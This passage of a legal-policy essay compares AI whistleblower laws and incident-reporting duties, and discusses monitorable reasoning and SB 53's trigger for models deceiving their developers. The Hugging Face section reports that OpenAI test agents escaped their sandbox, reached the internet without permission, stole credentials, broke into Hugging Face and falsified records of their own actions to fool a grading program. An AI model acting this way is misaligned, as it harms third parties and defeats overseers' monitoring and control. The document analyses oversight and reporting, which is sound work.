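- If the failure is exceptionally serious, workers can go outside without first raising it or showing such a fear, but the other conditions still apply.

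An NDA is void to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. Workers can claim uncapped compensation from an employment tribunal, and those dismissed for speaking up can ask the tribunal to keep their contract in force until the hearing.

These rules apply to staff at Google DeepMind's London headquarters, who may therefore have stronger rights to report a danger than the company's staff in California. But Britain has no general AI regulator, so a worker who fears that a model could help someone make a weapon may find no body on the list that clearly covers this risk.

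Workers lose the Act's protection if their disclosure is a crime, as disclosing official secrets can be, no matter how serious the danger they revealed. The Act does not protect intelligence staff at all.

For other officials and defence contractors, the exclusion means that the 1989 Act's damage test also affects whether they have a claim under the 1998 Act. If an engineer at a defence company reveals a dangerous fault in a weapon and the disclosure is damaging, the engineer commits a crime and has no claim if dismissed. If the disclosure is harmless, it is probably not a crime, and the engineer may have a claim. The exclusion rarely affects staff at an ordinary AI company, because English law does not generally treat passing on a company's secrets as theft.

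### Three proposals in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley and five other senators, three Republicans and three Democrats in all, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), known as S. 1792, in May 2025. Senator Coons (2025), one of the sponsors, explained that technology companies know much more about the dangers of their products than regulators or the public do. The bill would cover employees and independent contractors, including former ones, at any employer engaged in commerce. They could report:

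- a violation of federal law connected with AI
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security
- a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology.

A report of a security lapse would not have to meet any danger threshold, so an engineer who found model weights on a badly protected server would not have to predict what a thief might do with them.

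Read strictly, the wording about danger protects only someone who reports the company's failure to respond to a danger. A company could argue that an employee who reported a danger on the day they discovered it had no such failure to report yet. The words "reasonably believes" would help the employee, but Congress could remove the doubt by protecting reports of the danger itself.

Another problem is that the bill protects only a "lawful act" of providing information. The immunity in federal trade secret law covers only suspected violations of law, and a company's poor response to a danger may not count as one. An employer could therefore argue that giving technical evidence to an agency was unlawful and so unprotected. The argument might fail, since Congress is unlikely to intend the bill to exclude such evidence, but it resembles the exclusion for crimes in the British Act.

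The bill would protect disclosures to regulators, law enforcement agencies, any member of Congress, and managers or colleagues able to deal with the problem. It would not cover disclosures to journalists or independent watchdogs.

Under S. 1792, a worker who suffers retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, using the procedure that already applies to airline staff. That procedure has a poor record. Wilson and colleagues report that the investigation of a complaint by the Boeing whistleblower John Barnett took nearly four years. The bill would let workers go to a federal court, with a jury, if the department had not decided within 180 days. Successful workers would get their jobs back and receive twice their lost pay, plus compensation for other losses.

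Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* notes that employers could not use contracts or forced arbitration to remove these rights. The bill also bans retaliation in "post-employment" terms. That might cover a threat to former employees' shares, like the one in OpenAI's exit agreement, although the bill does not mention equity.

PolicySoup's tracking page for S. 1792, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, shows the bill still with the Senate committee that received it on the day it was introduced.

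In June 2026, Grassley and Coons also filed a nearly identical version as amendment 6115 to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as legislation it has to pass. The defence bill reached the full Senate on 15 June, according to Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784*. The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June lists the amendment among more than 500 filed that day and records that it was "ordered to lie on the table", meaning that it was available for later consideration. Filing is therefore weak evidence that an amendment will be adopted. *The Washington Sun* reported on 3 December that Congress was still considering additions to the defence bill, and there is no sign that the Senate has adopted this one.

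The Great American AI Act is a much broader bipartisan proposal that includes whistleblower provisions. It was still a draft in August 2026, when Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) called it a step forward "to an extent" but judged S. 1792 the strongest proposal in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. In July, House members had introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill drawn from the draft, which would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Representative Suhas Subramanyam was trying to get a committee to take up that bill in September, according to Kelley (2026) in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*.

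None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December. Any that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and supporters would have to introduce them again.

### The laws side by side

The table leaves out the amendment, which closely follows S. 1792, and the Great American AI Act, which was still a draft when last reported.

| Law | Whom it covers | What they may report | State of mind | Protected recipients | Can a contract waive it? | Main remedies |
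|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | Employees | Violation of law | Reasonable cause to believe | Government, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Bans rules and policies against reporting, without naming contracts | Damages, civil penalty up to $10,000, legal fees |
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or violation of SB 53's rules for developers | Reasonable cause to believe | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, covered colleagues who can act | No | Court orders, legal fees, other state remedies |
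| New York, section 740 | Employees, former employees, individual contractors | Violation of law, or substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Reasonable belief | Supervisors; public bodies, usually after trying to tell the employer | No express rule | Reinstatement, lost pay, civil penalty, sometimes punitive damages |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | Violation of law, or substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety | Good-faith belief | Government, courts, supervisors, company officers and directors | Bans some rules and policies, without naming contracts | Reinstatement, lost pay, damages, civil penalty |
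| EU directive with the AI Act | Workers, contractors, volunteers, shareholders, applicants, former staff | Breach of the AI Act or other listed EU law | Reasonable grounds to believe the information true | Employer, authorities; the public in limited cases | No | Set by each country; must include interim relief and full compensation |
| Britain, 1998 Act | Employees and other workers | Crime, breach of a legal duty, danger to any individual, environmental damage, miscarriage of justice, cover-up | Reasonable belief, with more conditions for outside recipients | Employer, lawyer, listed regulators; others in limited cases | No | Unlimited compensation, interim relief |
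| S. 1792 (not law) | Employees and contractors, present and former | Violation of federal law, poor response to a substantial and specific danger, security lapse | Reasonable belief | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, colleagues who can act | No | Reinstatement, double lost pay, compensation |

### How serious a danger should be

The main disagreement is whether an AI whistleblower law should cover any "substantial and specific danger" or only catastrophic risks. For dangers that break no law, SB 53 covers only catastrophic risks.

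The Institute for Law & AI prefers the broader wording because a risk can be very serious without meeting California's conditions. It points out that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act already uses such a threshold for government employees. The Institute sees whistleblower laws mainly as a cheap way for the government to obtain information. On that view, a high threshold does harm by cutting off early and partial warnings, which officials could check themselves.

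Sayidali and colleagues make a similar case with a real incident. During a cybersecurity test, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They ask what would have happened if an employee had foreseen this and warned the government. Under SB 53, the employee could have pointed to a model escaping its developer's control, but would also have needed reasonable cause to expect more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars of damage. S. 1792 sets no such figure. (They call New York the exception among states that mostly protect only reports of lawbreaking, but Illinois protects reports of danger too. They also credit the defence bill amendment with adding contractors, whom S. 1792 already covers.)

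Few people publicly argue for the narrower approach. Bullock and Arnold wrote in mid-2025 that industry had not substantially resisted S. 1792. Much of the published argument for narrow terms comes from supporters of whistleblower laws, who explain what limits they would accept.

Their main concern is that staff could steal trade secrets while claiming to give a warning. There is also a political argument for a narrow law, because a broader bill might fail and protect no one. The Institute thought that the drafters of SB 53 wanted to avoid controversy, and the bill did win approval from some prominent opponents of SB 1047, a broader California AI safety bill that the governor had vetoed.

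A low threshold may also invite disruptive claims. An employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work could report a vague danger first, and the company would have to defend the dismissal in court. This worry is more reasonable under S. 1792 because the bill would apply to almost any employer that uses AI and to any federal violation "related to or committed during" the development or use of AI. Read literally, the bill could cover a wage dispute at an AI company.

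The trade secret argument is a better reason to limit who can receive a report than to raise the threshold of harm for protection. The danger described in a report about a biological weapon would easily count as catastrophic in California, yet the report might contain the company's most sensitive information. Wilson and colleagues say a worker can often report the result of a safety test without revealing how the company built the model, and can give any necessary secrets only to the authorities. They know of few whistleblowers who have revealed trade secrets, although companies may not publicise such cases.

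The worry about disruptive claims is harder to dismiss, but lawmakers can address it more directly. If the law requires a reasonable belief in a specific danger, a claim invented to keep a job should fail. Bullock and Arnold expect the bill to exclude reports of highly speculative harms for this reason, "for better or worse". New York also lets a judge order a worker to pay the employer's legal costs if a claim had no basis in law or fact. Congress could limit S. 1792 to violations that concern safety or security, which would exclude wage disputes without requiring workers to predict 50 casualties.

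As a compromise for companies worried about their secrets, the Institute has suggested keeping the lower danger threshold but protecting only reports to a designated government office or hotline that can handle them securely. S. 1792 would instead protect a report to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, many of whose offices have no experience of storing the details of an AI model's security.

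## Company safety reports, outside evaluators and the OpenAI dismissals of 2026

Whistleblower laws work only if someone inside a company decides to speak. A reporting duty depends less on individual courage, because it obliges the company itself to tell the authorities about certain events. California has required this of frontier developers since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. Some companies have begun to let outside evaluators examine their models and accidents, but no law settles how freely staff may talk to the evaluators. That question became pressing in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been its technical contact for an outside investigation.

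### What a company must report

SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another authority that can respond. Four kinds of event count:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
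- A catastrophic risk, as SB 53 defines it, comes about and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Behaviour that the developer set out to provoke in a test does not count.

Only the deception trigger can apply before any harm occurs. The theft of a model's weights does not trigger a report if nobody is injured, and neither does a safety test that managers cut short.

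The law's routine disclosures may be more useful to the employee with the document about such a test. Normally every three months, large developers must send the Office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part, though they need not use any. They may remove trade secrets and security details, but must describe and justify the removals as far as they safely can and keep the full version for five years. If the document shows that one of these summaries misled the public about catastrophic risk, the employee can report a breach of SB 53.

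New York's RAISE Act shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. A short deadline gets a warning to officials while they can still act on it, but the first reports lack detail and are sometimes wrong.

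California's incident reports rely on the company to recognise an incident and admit to it, so an agency that receives no report cannot tell whether an incident occurred. Illinois's SB 315 addresses part of this problem and will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. No other state had required this, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

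Staff still matter under all these laws, but someone who knows that the company hid a reportable incident can report that breach without having to show how serious the danger was.

### Federal proposals and Amodei's plan

In September 2026, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed the terms from a Reuters report based on aides and others close to the talks. The government would be able to block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted any deal to require developers to work with government experts.

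The draft would also override state AI laws. The senators had published no text by mid-September, so it was unclear what would happen to the state reporting duties. If Congress removed them without enacting federal ones, the government would again depend on companies that volunteer information and on staff who risk speaking out. The FRONTIER Act, the separate House bill, would at least require audits and transparency reports.

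Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed going further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training as well as risky releases. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would let the leading companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

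That objection has some force against any regulation that a market leader proposes. But a company would find the evaluators the hardest part of the plan to turn to its own advantage. The company decides what goes into its incident report, and an evaluator who works in the building may notice something it left out, if staff are willing to answer questions.

### The right to ask under the Freedom of Information Act

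Britain made a similar change from limiting punishment to requiring disclosure, though it took more than a decade. Under the 1989 Act, an official who leaked a Cabinet paper on housing no longer risked prison, but the public still had no right to see the paper. Parliament created that right in the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which came fully into force in January 2005.

Anyone can now ask a public authority whether it holds certain information and obtain a copy, normally within 20 working days. The department would generally need a listed exemption to withhold the housing paper. For most exemptions, it must also weigh the public interest in secrecy against the public interest in disclosure. A requester who disagrees can complain to the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator, and then appeal to a tribunal.

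The 2000 Act therefore requires officials to weigh the harm of releasing a document against the value of what it would reveal, which the 1989 Act does not let a jury do. Suppose releasing a defence document would cause some harm but also expose a serious blunder. A department that receives a request for the document has to compare the two, and may have to release it. An official who leaked the same document could not use the blunder as a defence.

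The Freedom of Information Act lets journalists choose what to ask, but the AI laws give outsiders no comparable right. Under SB 53, the company decides whether an event fits the definition of an incident, and its report goes to officials. California exempts these reports from its public records law and will publish only an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027. There are decent reasons for this, since a detailed report might show attackers where a company is weak, and companies might write less frankly if the public could read their reports. But people outside government cannot check whether a particular company has reported a particular incident.

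Britain's right to information also covers only public bodies. A person in London could use it to ask a government department what Google DeepMind had told it about a model, but not to ask the company itself. The department could often refuse under the exemptions for information given in confidence and for commercial interests.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The reporting rules look different when applied to a real accident. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. AI agents running on these models broke out of their isolated environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, the company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) sets out what happened:

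- **Late May:** A team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled the next problem did not know how significant this was.
- **4 to 8 July:** The agents' activity crashed an internal software service. OpenAI rebuilt it, unintentionally wiping the message board, and resumed the tests. The agents soon set up another board.
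- **10 to 13 July:** The agents obtained passwords and other credentials, broke into Hugging Face and took some private data.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion.
- **19 July:** A security alert led OpenAI to the agents, which were by then inside one of its own research clusters.
- **20 and 21 July:** OpenAI connected the agents to the Hugging Face attack, notified the company and disclosed its part in public.

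OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that no human had directed the agents' dangerous actions. It also reported that the events had not affected customer data.

It is far from certain that SB 53 required a report. The attack killed or injured nobody and caused far less than a billion dollars of damage, so only the rule about deception could apply. The outside investigators later found that agents had worked hard to falsify the records of their own actions, and had succeeded in small trials in about 7% of the records examined. The agents were trying to fool the program they thought would grade their test. A regulator could call that deceiving the developer's monitoring, and could add that OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. OpenAI could answer that small trials aimed at a grading program did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

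Whether OpenAI met the reporting deadlines also depends on when it "discovered" the problem. Counting from the alert on 19 July, it told the public soon enough to meet even New York's 72-hour limit. But if discovery came when one of its teams saw the message board in late May, California's 15 days ran out in June, before the attack on Hugging Face began. The sightings in May were probably not a critical incident by themselves, but they were an early warning that might have prevented one, and no reporting duty clearly covered them.

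OpenAI was slower to disclose other incidents. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German wiki site, and the company reportedly knew for months but disclosed this only after independent researchers had. By the start of October, OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents and conceded that it needed clearer standards for disclosure.

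### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate the attack independently. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, began work at OpenAI's offices on 29 July. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report.

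OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could cover, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, mainly about the agents' behaviour and reasoning. The agreement excluded questions about whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had penetrated its systems, and whether its own investigation and planned remedies were adequate. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the data.

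Within those limits, the investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They had planned to spend two days on site with a selection of about 285 agent records. When their draft reports pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually gave them about 1,300 records. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth about what the agents had done and how the company had compiled the data.

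OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general account of the terms. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in METR's private version. METR said the company had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. METR also admitted that it worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its editing decisions, although it stood by its conclusions.

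An evaluator who needs another invitation is in a weaker position than an inspector with a legal right of entry. METR could ask OpenAI for records but could not retrieve them from the company's systems itself, and it could not run the main model involved. Unlike the commissioner that the Law Commission proposed for official secrets, METR had no power to compel cooperation, so it depended on OpenAI's consent and the helpfulness of its staff.

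### The dismissals of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

In early October, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

According to Nolan, the newspaper reported that OpenAI had dismissed them for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI did not name the organisation, and nobody has established that it was METR in all three cases, though many readers will assume so. Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. If so, the company had a plausible reason for concern, because its own agents had broken into that infrastructure only weeks before and a description of it might help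 an attacker.

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they gave a different account of each dismissal, and they added details on social media.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, in person but not in writing, that the reason for his dismissal was how he had communicated with METR. He replied in a post, "Talking to METR was my job" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). According to the letter, the company was writing its policies for the investigation as it went along, and Korbak tried to follow them as they stood at the time.

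Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models "monitorable", meaning people can still read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The three wrote that he had kept his managers informed, discussed the work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. His work raises a harder problem than Korbak's because some of the people he dealt with may have worked for OpenAI's competitors.

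By Wang's account, OpenAI told her it had dismissed her over her access to an executive's email, so her case did not concern disclosure. She said she had received the access for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it to the executive within minutes.

In the letter, the three also deny a rumour that they leaked a story about OpenAI's Astra model to *The Information*, a technology publication. They mention another rumour, about a memo to the board, and complain that OpenAI never raised it with them.

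OpenAI replied on 9 October that it had dismissed the three after a "thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, but it gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face.

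| | What both sides accept or reporters have confirmed | What the researchers maintain | What OpenAI maintains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dismissals | OpenAI dismissed all three and cited its rules on information | It wanted to put its near-term corporate interests before safety, in Balesni's view | It acted on a breach of trust after an investigation |
| The rules | OpenAI had rules on sensitive information | Rules for this work were still developing, and they followed the norms of the time | The policies were clear |
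| What they shared | Neither side has published it | They stayed within their jobs, and Balesni removed sensitive details | They mishandled sensitive information |
| Effect on other staff | The three have warned of one | Staff are afraid to speak | The dismissals had nothing to do with speaking out |

The public evidence does not show which side is right. OpenAI might have strong evidence that it cannot release without making the breach worse or exposing former employees' private conduct, or the researchers might have done nothing unusual. The researchers' accounts are specific, which makes them somewhat more credible, but all three researchers and the company have an obvious interest in the outcome. OpenAI dismissed them over an alleged breach and has not publicly claimed that the disclosures did any damage. The blanket rule in section 2 likewise did not require damage.

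Officials were already investigating OpenAI. In August Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, a legal order to produce evidence, over the Hugging Face incident, and other states asked for information, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). California's attorney general issued another subpoena around the time of the dismissals, in an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks. Nolan also mentions an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. None of the reports describes these as inquiries into the dismissals. Representative Greg Casar did respond to the dismissals, writing that it looked as though OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers" and promising to demand an explanation.

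### Private evaluators as recipients

Casar's description is legally doubtful. In a post that Nolan reproduces, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI explained that California's whistleblower protections do not cover disclosures to private third parties or the press. Bullock knew of no law that would protect a disclosure to an outside AI safety organisation, and thought there probably should not be one. He did not conclude that OpenAI was right to dismiss the three, because he did not know what they had shared or with whom.

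Bullock does not explain in the post why the law should exclude such organisations, but there are good reasons to do so. Any group can call itself a safety organisation. It may have no secure way to store a model's technical details, and its funders or its staff's former employers may include the company's rivals. Officials are subject to public law and can use what they learn to investigate or prosecute. A private evaluator has to keep a secret only if a contract or trade secret law requires it, and can usually do little with evidence of danger except publish it or pass it on.

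The three researchers based their argument on how safety work gets done and did not answer Bullock directly. Korbak and colleagues wrote that close communication had been essential to building trust during the Hugging Face investigation, and that people cannot work this way if conduct that was normal one month can end a career the next. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to stop working with METR or greatly reduce its access. They asked the company to keep Sam Altman's public promise of 12 September to give independent evaluators continuing access like that of employees.

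METR's report supports them on the practical point. Its investigators got better data because they could go back to OpenAI's researchers, ask how the company had selected the records and tell them what was missing. An employee who fears dismissal for saying slightly too much will tend to hold back, and the evaluator may never learn that a dataset was incomplete. The effect could be strong even if OpenAI had excellent grounds for all three dismissals, because colleagues cannot see those grounds.

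But this argument supports only contact that the company has approved. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, not to let employees send secrets to any evaluator without permission. Bullock could agree with that request and still oppose a new legal protection. The two positions conflict mainly where a company invites an evaluator and then punishes an employee for answering the evaluator's questions. A law that put evaluators inside the labs, as Amodei proposes, would have to specify whether staff who answer them are protected, and whether the company or the government decides what can be discussed.

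### Ponting's MP and Korbak's evaluator

The choice of recipient also mattered at Clive Ponting's trial, where the judge rejected his argument that he had a duty to send the *Belgrano* papers to an MP.

An MP has a stronger claim than METR to receive a secret without the organisation's consent. Voters elect MPs to hold ministers to account, and MPs can question ministers in public. METR's role at OpenAI came from an agreement with the company, which also limited what METR could examine and publish. OpenAI's whistleblowing policy reflects this difference. It counts Congress as an outside authority, so it promises protection to an employee who takes a concern to a member of Congress, the nearest American equivalent of Ponting's choice, but not to one who takes the same concern to METR without approval.

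Legislators are often badly placed to judge technical evidence, though. METR's team needed three visits and an enormous amount of computing to make sense of about 1,300 agent records, and still warned that its AI assistants had probably made mistakes it had not caught. Few congressional offices could attempt this. An employee with such evidence would do better to approach the AI safety researchers at the Commerce Department, who are part of a federal authority and should therefore qualify as recipients under SB 53. Their existence makes Bullock's position easier to accept, if they have the staff and the willingness to act on what they receive.

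Korbak maintains that speaking to METR was his job and that the dispute is over how he did it, whereas Ponting knew that sending papers to an MP was no part of his. By his own account, Korbak is more like a press officer whose department decides afterwards that a briefing went too far. Such an official could rely on the 1989 Act's defence of reasonable belief in authority. Most employees in California have no general equivalent, because a company can dismiss them without showing that they broke a rule, let alone that they knew they were breaking it.

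## Whether a harm threshold works when harm is uncertain or widely spread

A burglary that follows a leak has a victim, a date and a fairly clear cause, so a jury can decide whether the leak led to it. Diffuse harm lacks at least one of these. It may be spread thinly across many people, be only probable, build up from many small causes, or appear years later. This makes both kinds of harm threshold harder to apply, but in different ways, because a damage test concerns harm caused by a disclosure, while a danger threshold concerns harm that the disclosure reveals.

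### Four kinds of diffuse harm

Small losses can add up across many people. Suppose an employee publishes the email addresses of ten million users, and each receives a little more spam. The total nuisance is large, but no user has suffered anything a jury would call serious. A damage test that lists injuries, as the 1989 Act's section on defence does, has no obvious way to count the total. Danger thresholds have a similar gap. An employee who finds that a product slightly harms millions of people may be unable to name anyone in serious danger, and California's SB 53 counts only the casualties of a single incident.

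A harm threshold is also hard to apply to a small chance of disaster. Suppose a leaked security diagram raises the yearly chance of a devastating theft from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500. The leak has doubled the risk, but the theft is still very unlikely, so a prosecutor could hardly show that the leak was "likely" to cause it. The Campaign for Freedom of Information and ARTICLE 19 explain that in freedom of information cases, harm counts as likely if it "may very well" happen, even if it is less probable than not. A criminal court might read the 1989 Act more strictly, but 1 in 500 would fail on either reading. Under a danger threshold, a worker would have to make the difficult argument that a disaster which probably won't happen is still serious enough to report.

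Individually harmless disclosures can also combine to reveal a secret. Twenty engineers might each mention one detail of a training run, such as the number of chips or the mix of data, and a rival could reconstruct the method from all twenty details. If a court judges each disclosure separately, it might find nobody guilty, or only the engineer who spoke last. In the 1970s, ministers used this argument to defend broad secrecy.

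Evidence of danger can be just as scattered. Before the Hugging Face attack, one OpenAI team had seen the agents' message board, and others later dealt with the software crash. A worker who knew about only one of these events might well have lacked the evidence to meet a danger threshold, while an official who had heard about both could have seen a pattern.

Harm may be delayed or have several causes. A leaked research method might contribute to a cyberattack five years later, after the attackers have combined it with published papers and their own work. A prosecutor who brings charges before the attack has no attack to show the jury, and one who waits may be unable to prove what difference the leak made. Workers who warn of slow harm also have trouble showing the harm early and proving its cause later.

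When a damage test fails in these ways, someone who did real harm may escape conviction, whereas a failed danger threshold leaves a worker who noticed something important unprotected and may discourage the next one from speaking up. Uncertainty is therefore a reason to make danger thresholds easier to meet but to keep damage tests demanding, because relaxing those tests would mean imprisoning people for harm that is only guessed at.

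### How US courts read "substantial and specific danger"

New York, Illinois and the federal AI whistleblower bill, S. 1792, all use the phrase "substantial and specific danger". So does the federal Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers civil servants, and the most useful rulings on the phrase's meaning come from cases under that Act. Those rulings do not bind a state court interpreting its own state's law, but if Congress passed S. 1792, a federal court would probably look to them because it reuses the phrase.

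The leading ruling is *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), from the Federal Circuit, an appeals court that for many years heard all appeals raising only a federal whistleblower claim. Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, had told *The Washington Post* and a congressional aide in late 2003 that her force was short of money and officers. The Interior Department dismissed her, and she lost her appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which decides civil servants' employment disputes. The Board thought she had merely disagreed with a policy, and that the law protects such disagreement only when no reasonable person could defend the policy.

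The judges held that the Board had wrongly applied a test meant for claims of gross mismanagement. Any decision about a police budget trades safety against cost, so the Board's approach could have excluded almost any warning about too few officers. An AI company could similarly describe the release of a model with known weaknesses as a judgement about acceptable risk. That description alone would not defeat a worker's claim under the reasoning in *Chambers*.

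The court then gave three factors for deciding whether a danger is substantial and specific:

- **Likelihood:** a disclosure should have no protection if the harm could happen only "under speculative or improbable conditions".
- **Timing:** harm in the near future counts for much more than harm in the distant future.
- **Nature:** the court considers how bad the consequences would be.

Likelihood and timing affect whether the danger is specific, and the consequences affect whether it is substantial. The court did not explain how to weigh these factors against each other. In particular, it did not say whether a terrible consequence can make up for a low probability, which is the question that matters most for AI.

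An example in the ruling suggests that a harm threshold can sometimes work when harm is uncertain. The judges quoted a 1978 Senate report, according to which the law would protect a nuclear engineer who said that a reactor's cooling system was inadequate, but not an environmental official who complained generally that the agency was doing too little. A reactor with poor cooling may run for years without an accident, so Congress seems to have wanted the law to cover more than probable disasters. The engineer has a stronger claim than the official because the engineer can name the part that might fail and explain what would follow.

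The case returned to the Federal Circuit in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), and this time the court ruled that one of Chambers's statements was protected. She had told the reporter that crashes were becoming more common on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, where often only two of the recommended four officers were on duty. She identified a road, a cause and a harm that had already happened. Her expertise in public safety helped show that her belief was reasonable. But the law did not protect her disclosure that she had asked for $8 million more, because the figure alone revealed no danger.

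It is hard to predict how a judge will apply this standard. Before the 2010 ruling, two members of the Merit Systems Protection Board disagreed about the same newspaper article. One would also have protected Chambers's remark that she had too few officers to cover Washington's parks, while the other would have protected nothing she said. The dispute ended only when the Board cancelled her dismissal in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2011), about seven years after she spoke to the reporter.

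The Federal Circuit said that workers do not always have to wait until somebody is hurt, and can instead describe in detail the circumstances that make harm likely. It cited earlier cases. In one, a designer of body armour was protected when he warned that real mines were far more powerful than the ones he had been told to design for. In another, an employee at an agency that transported nuclear weapons objected to a plan to hand safety management to people without the right training, and her complaint was detailed enough for her case to proceed.

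The danger can also be to a fairly small group. The Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024) notes that the Board has not limited the word "public" to the population at large. So a warning about a few dozen workers breathing toxic dust may meet this standard, while a warning about a tiny risk to everyone may not.

### Dangers the courts found too speculative

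The ruling that comes closest to addressing a low-probability catastrophe is the Federal Circuit's *Standley v. Merit Systems Protection Board* (2017). Vaughn Standley, an engineer at the Energy Department, worked on satellite instruments that detect nuclear explosions. He told his supervisor that the country needed a third version of one instrument, and the supervisor considered ending its funding. Standley later failed to get a promotion and alleged retaliation. He argued that the public would be in danger if the government could no longer detect nuclear explosions.

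The judges saw no error in the Board's reasons for rejecting Standley's claim. He had not alleged any quantifiable harm or said how likely it was, so the danger was only a possibility at some undefined time. His claim failed even though the consequences of missing a nuclear explosion could be as grave as any.

*Standley* is weak authority, though, because the court marked it nonprecedential and Standley, who represented himself, did not challenge the Board's findings on this point. Other senior officials also opposed funding the instrument, which made the dispute look like one about policy. The safest inference is that a worker should explain how the disaster could happen and give some evidence of how likely it is.

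Charles Abrahamsen, a surgeon at a veterans' hospital, had much better evidence. He told colleagues that spinal anaesthesia was safer than general anaesthesia for hip and knee replacements, and he presented research linking general anaesthesia to a fivefold increase in strokes. He still lost in *Abrahamsen v. United States Department of Veterans Affairs* (2021), an unpublished decision by a different appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit. Everyone accepted that the overall risk of complications was "very, very low". Nobody had shown that general anaesthesia caused the bad outcomes he discussed, and its use met the accepted standard of care. Abrahamsen had also wrongly assumed that the other surgeons never used spinal anaesthesia.

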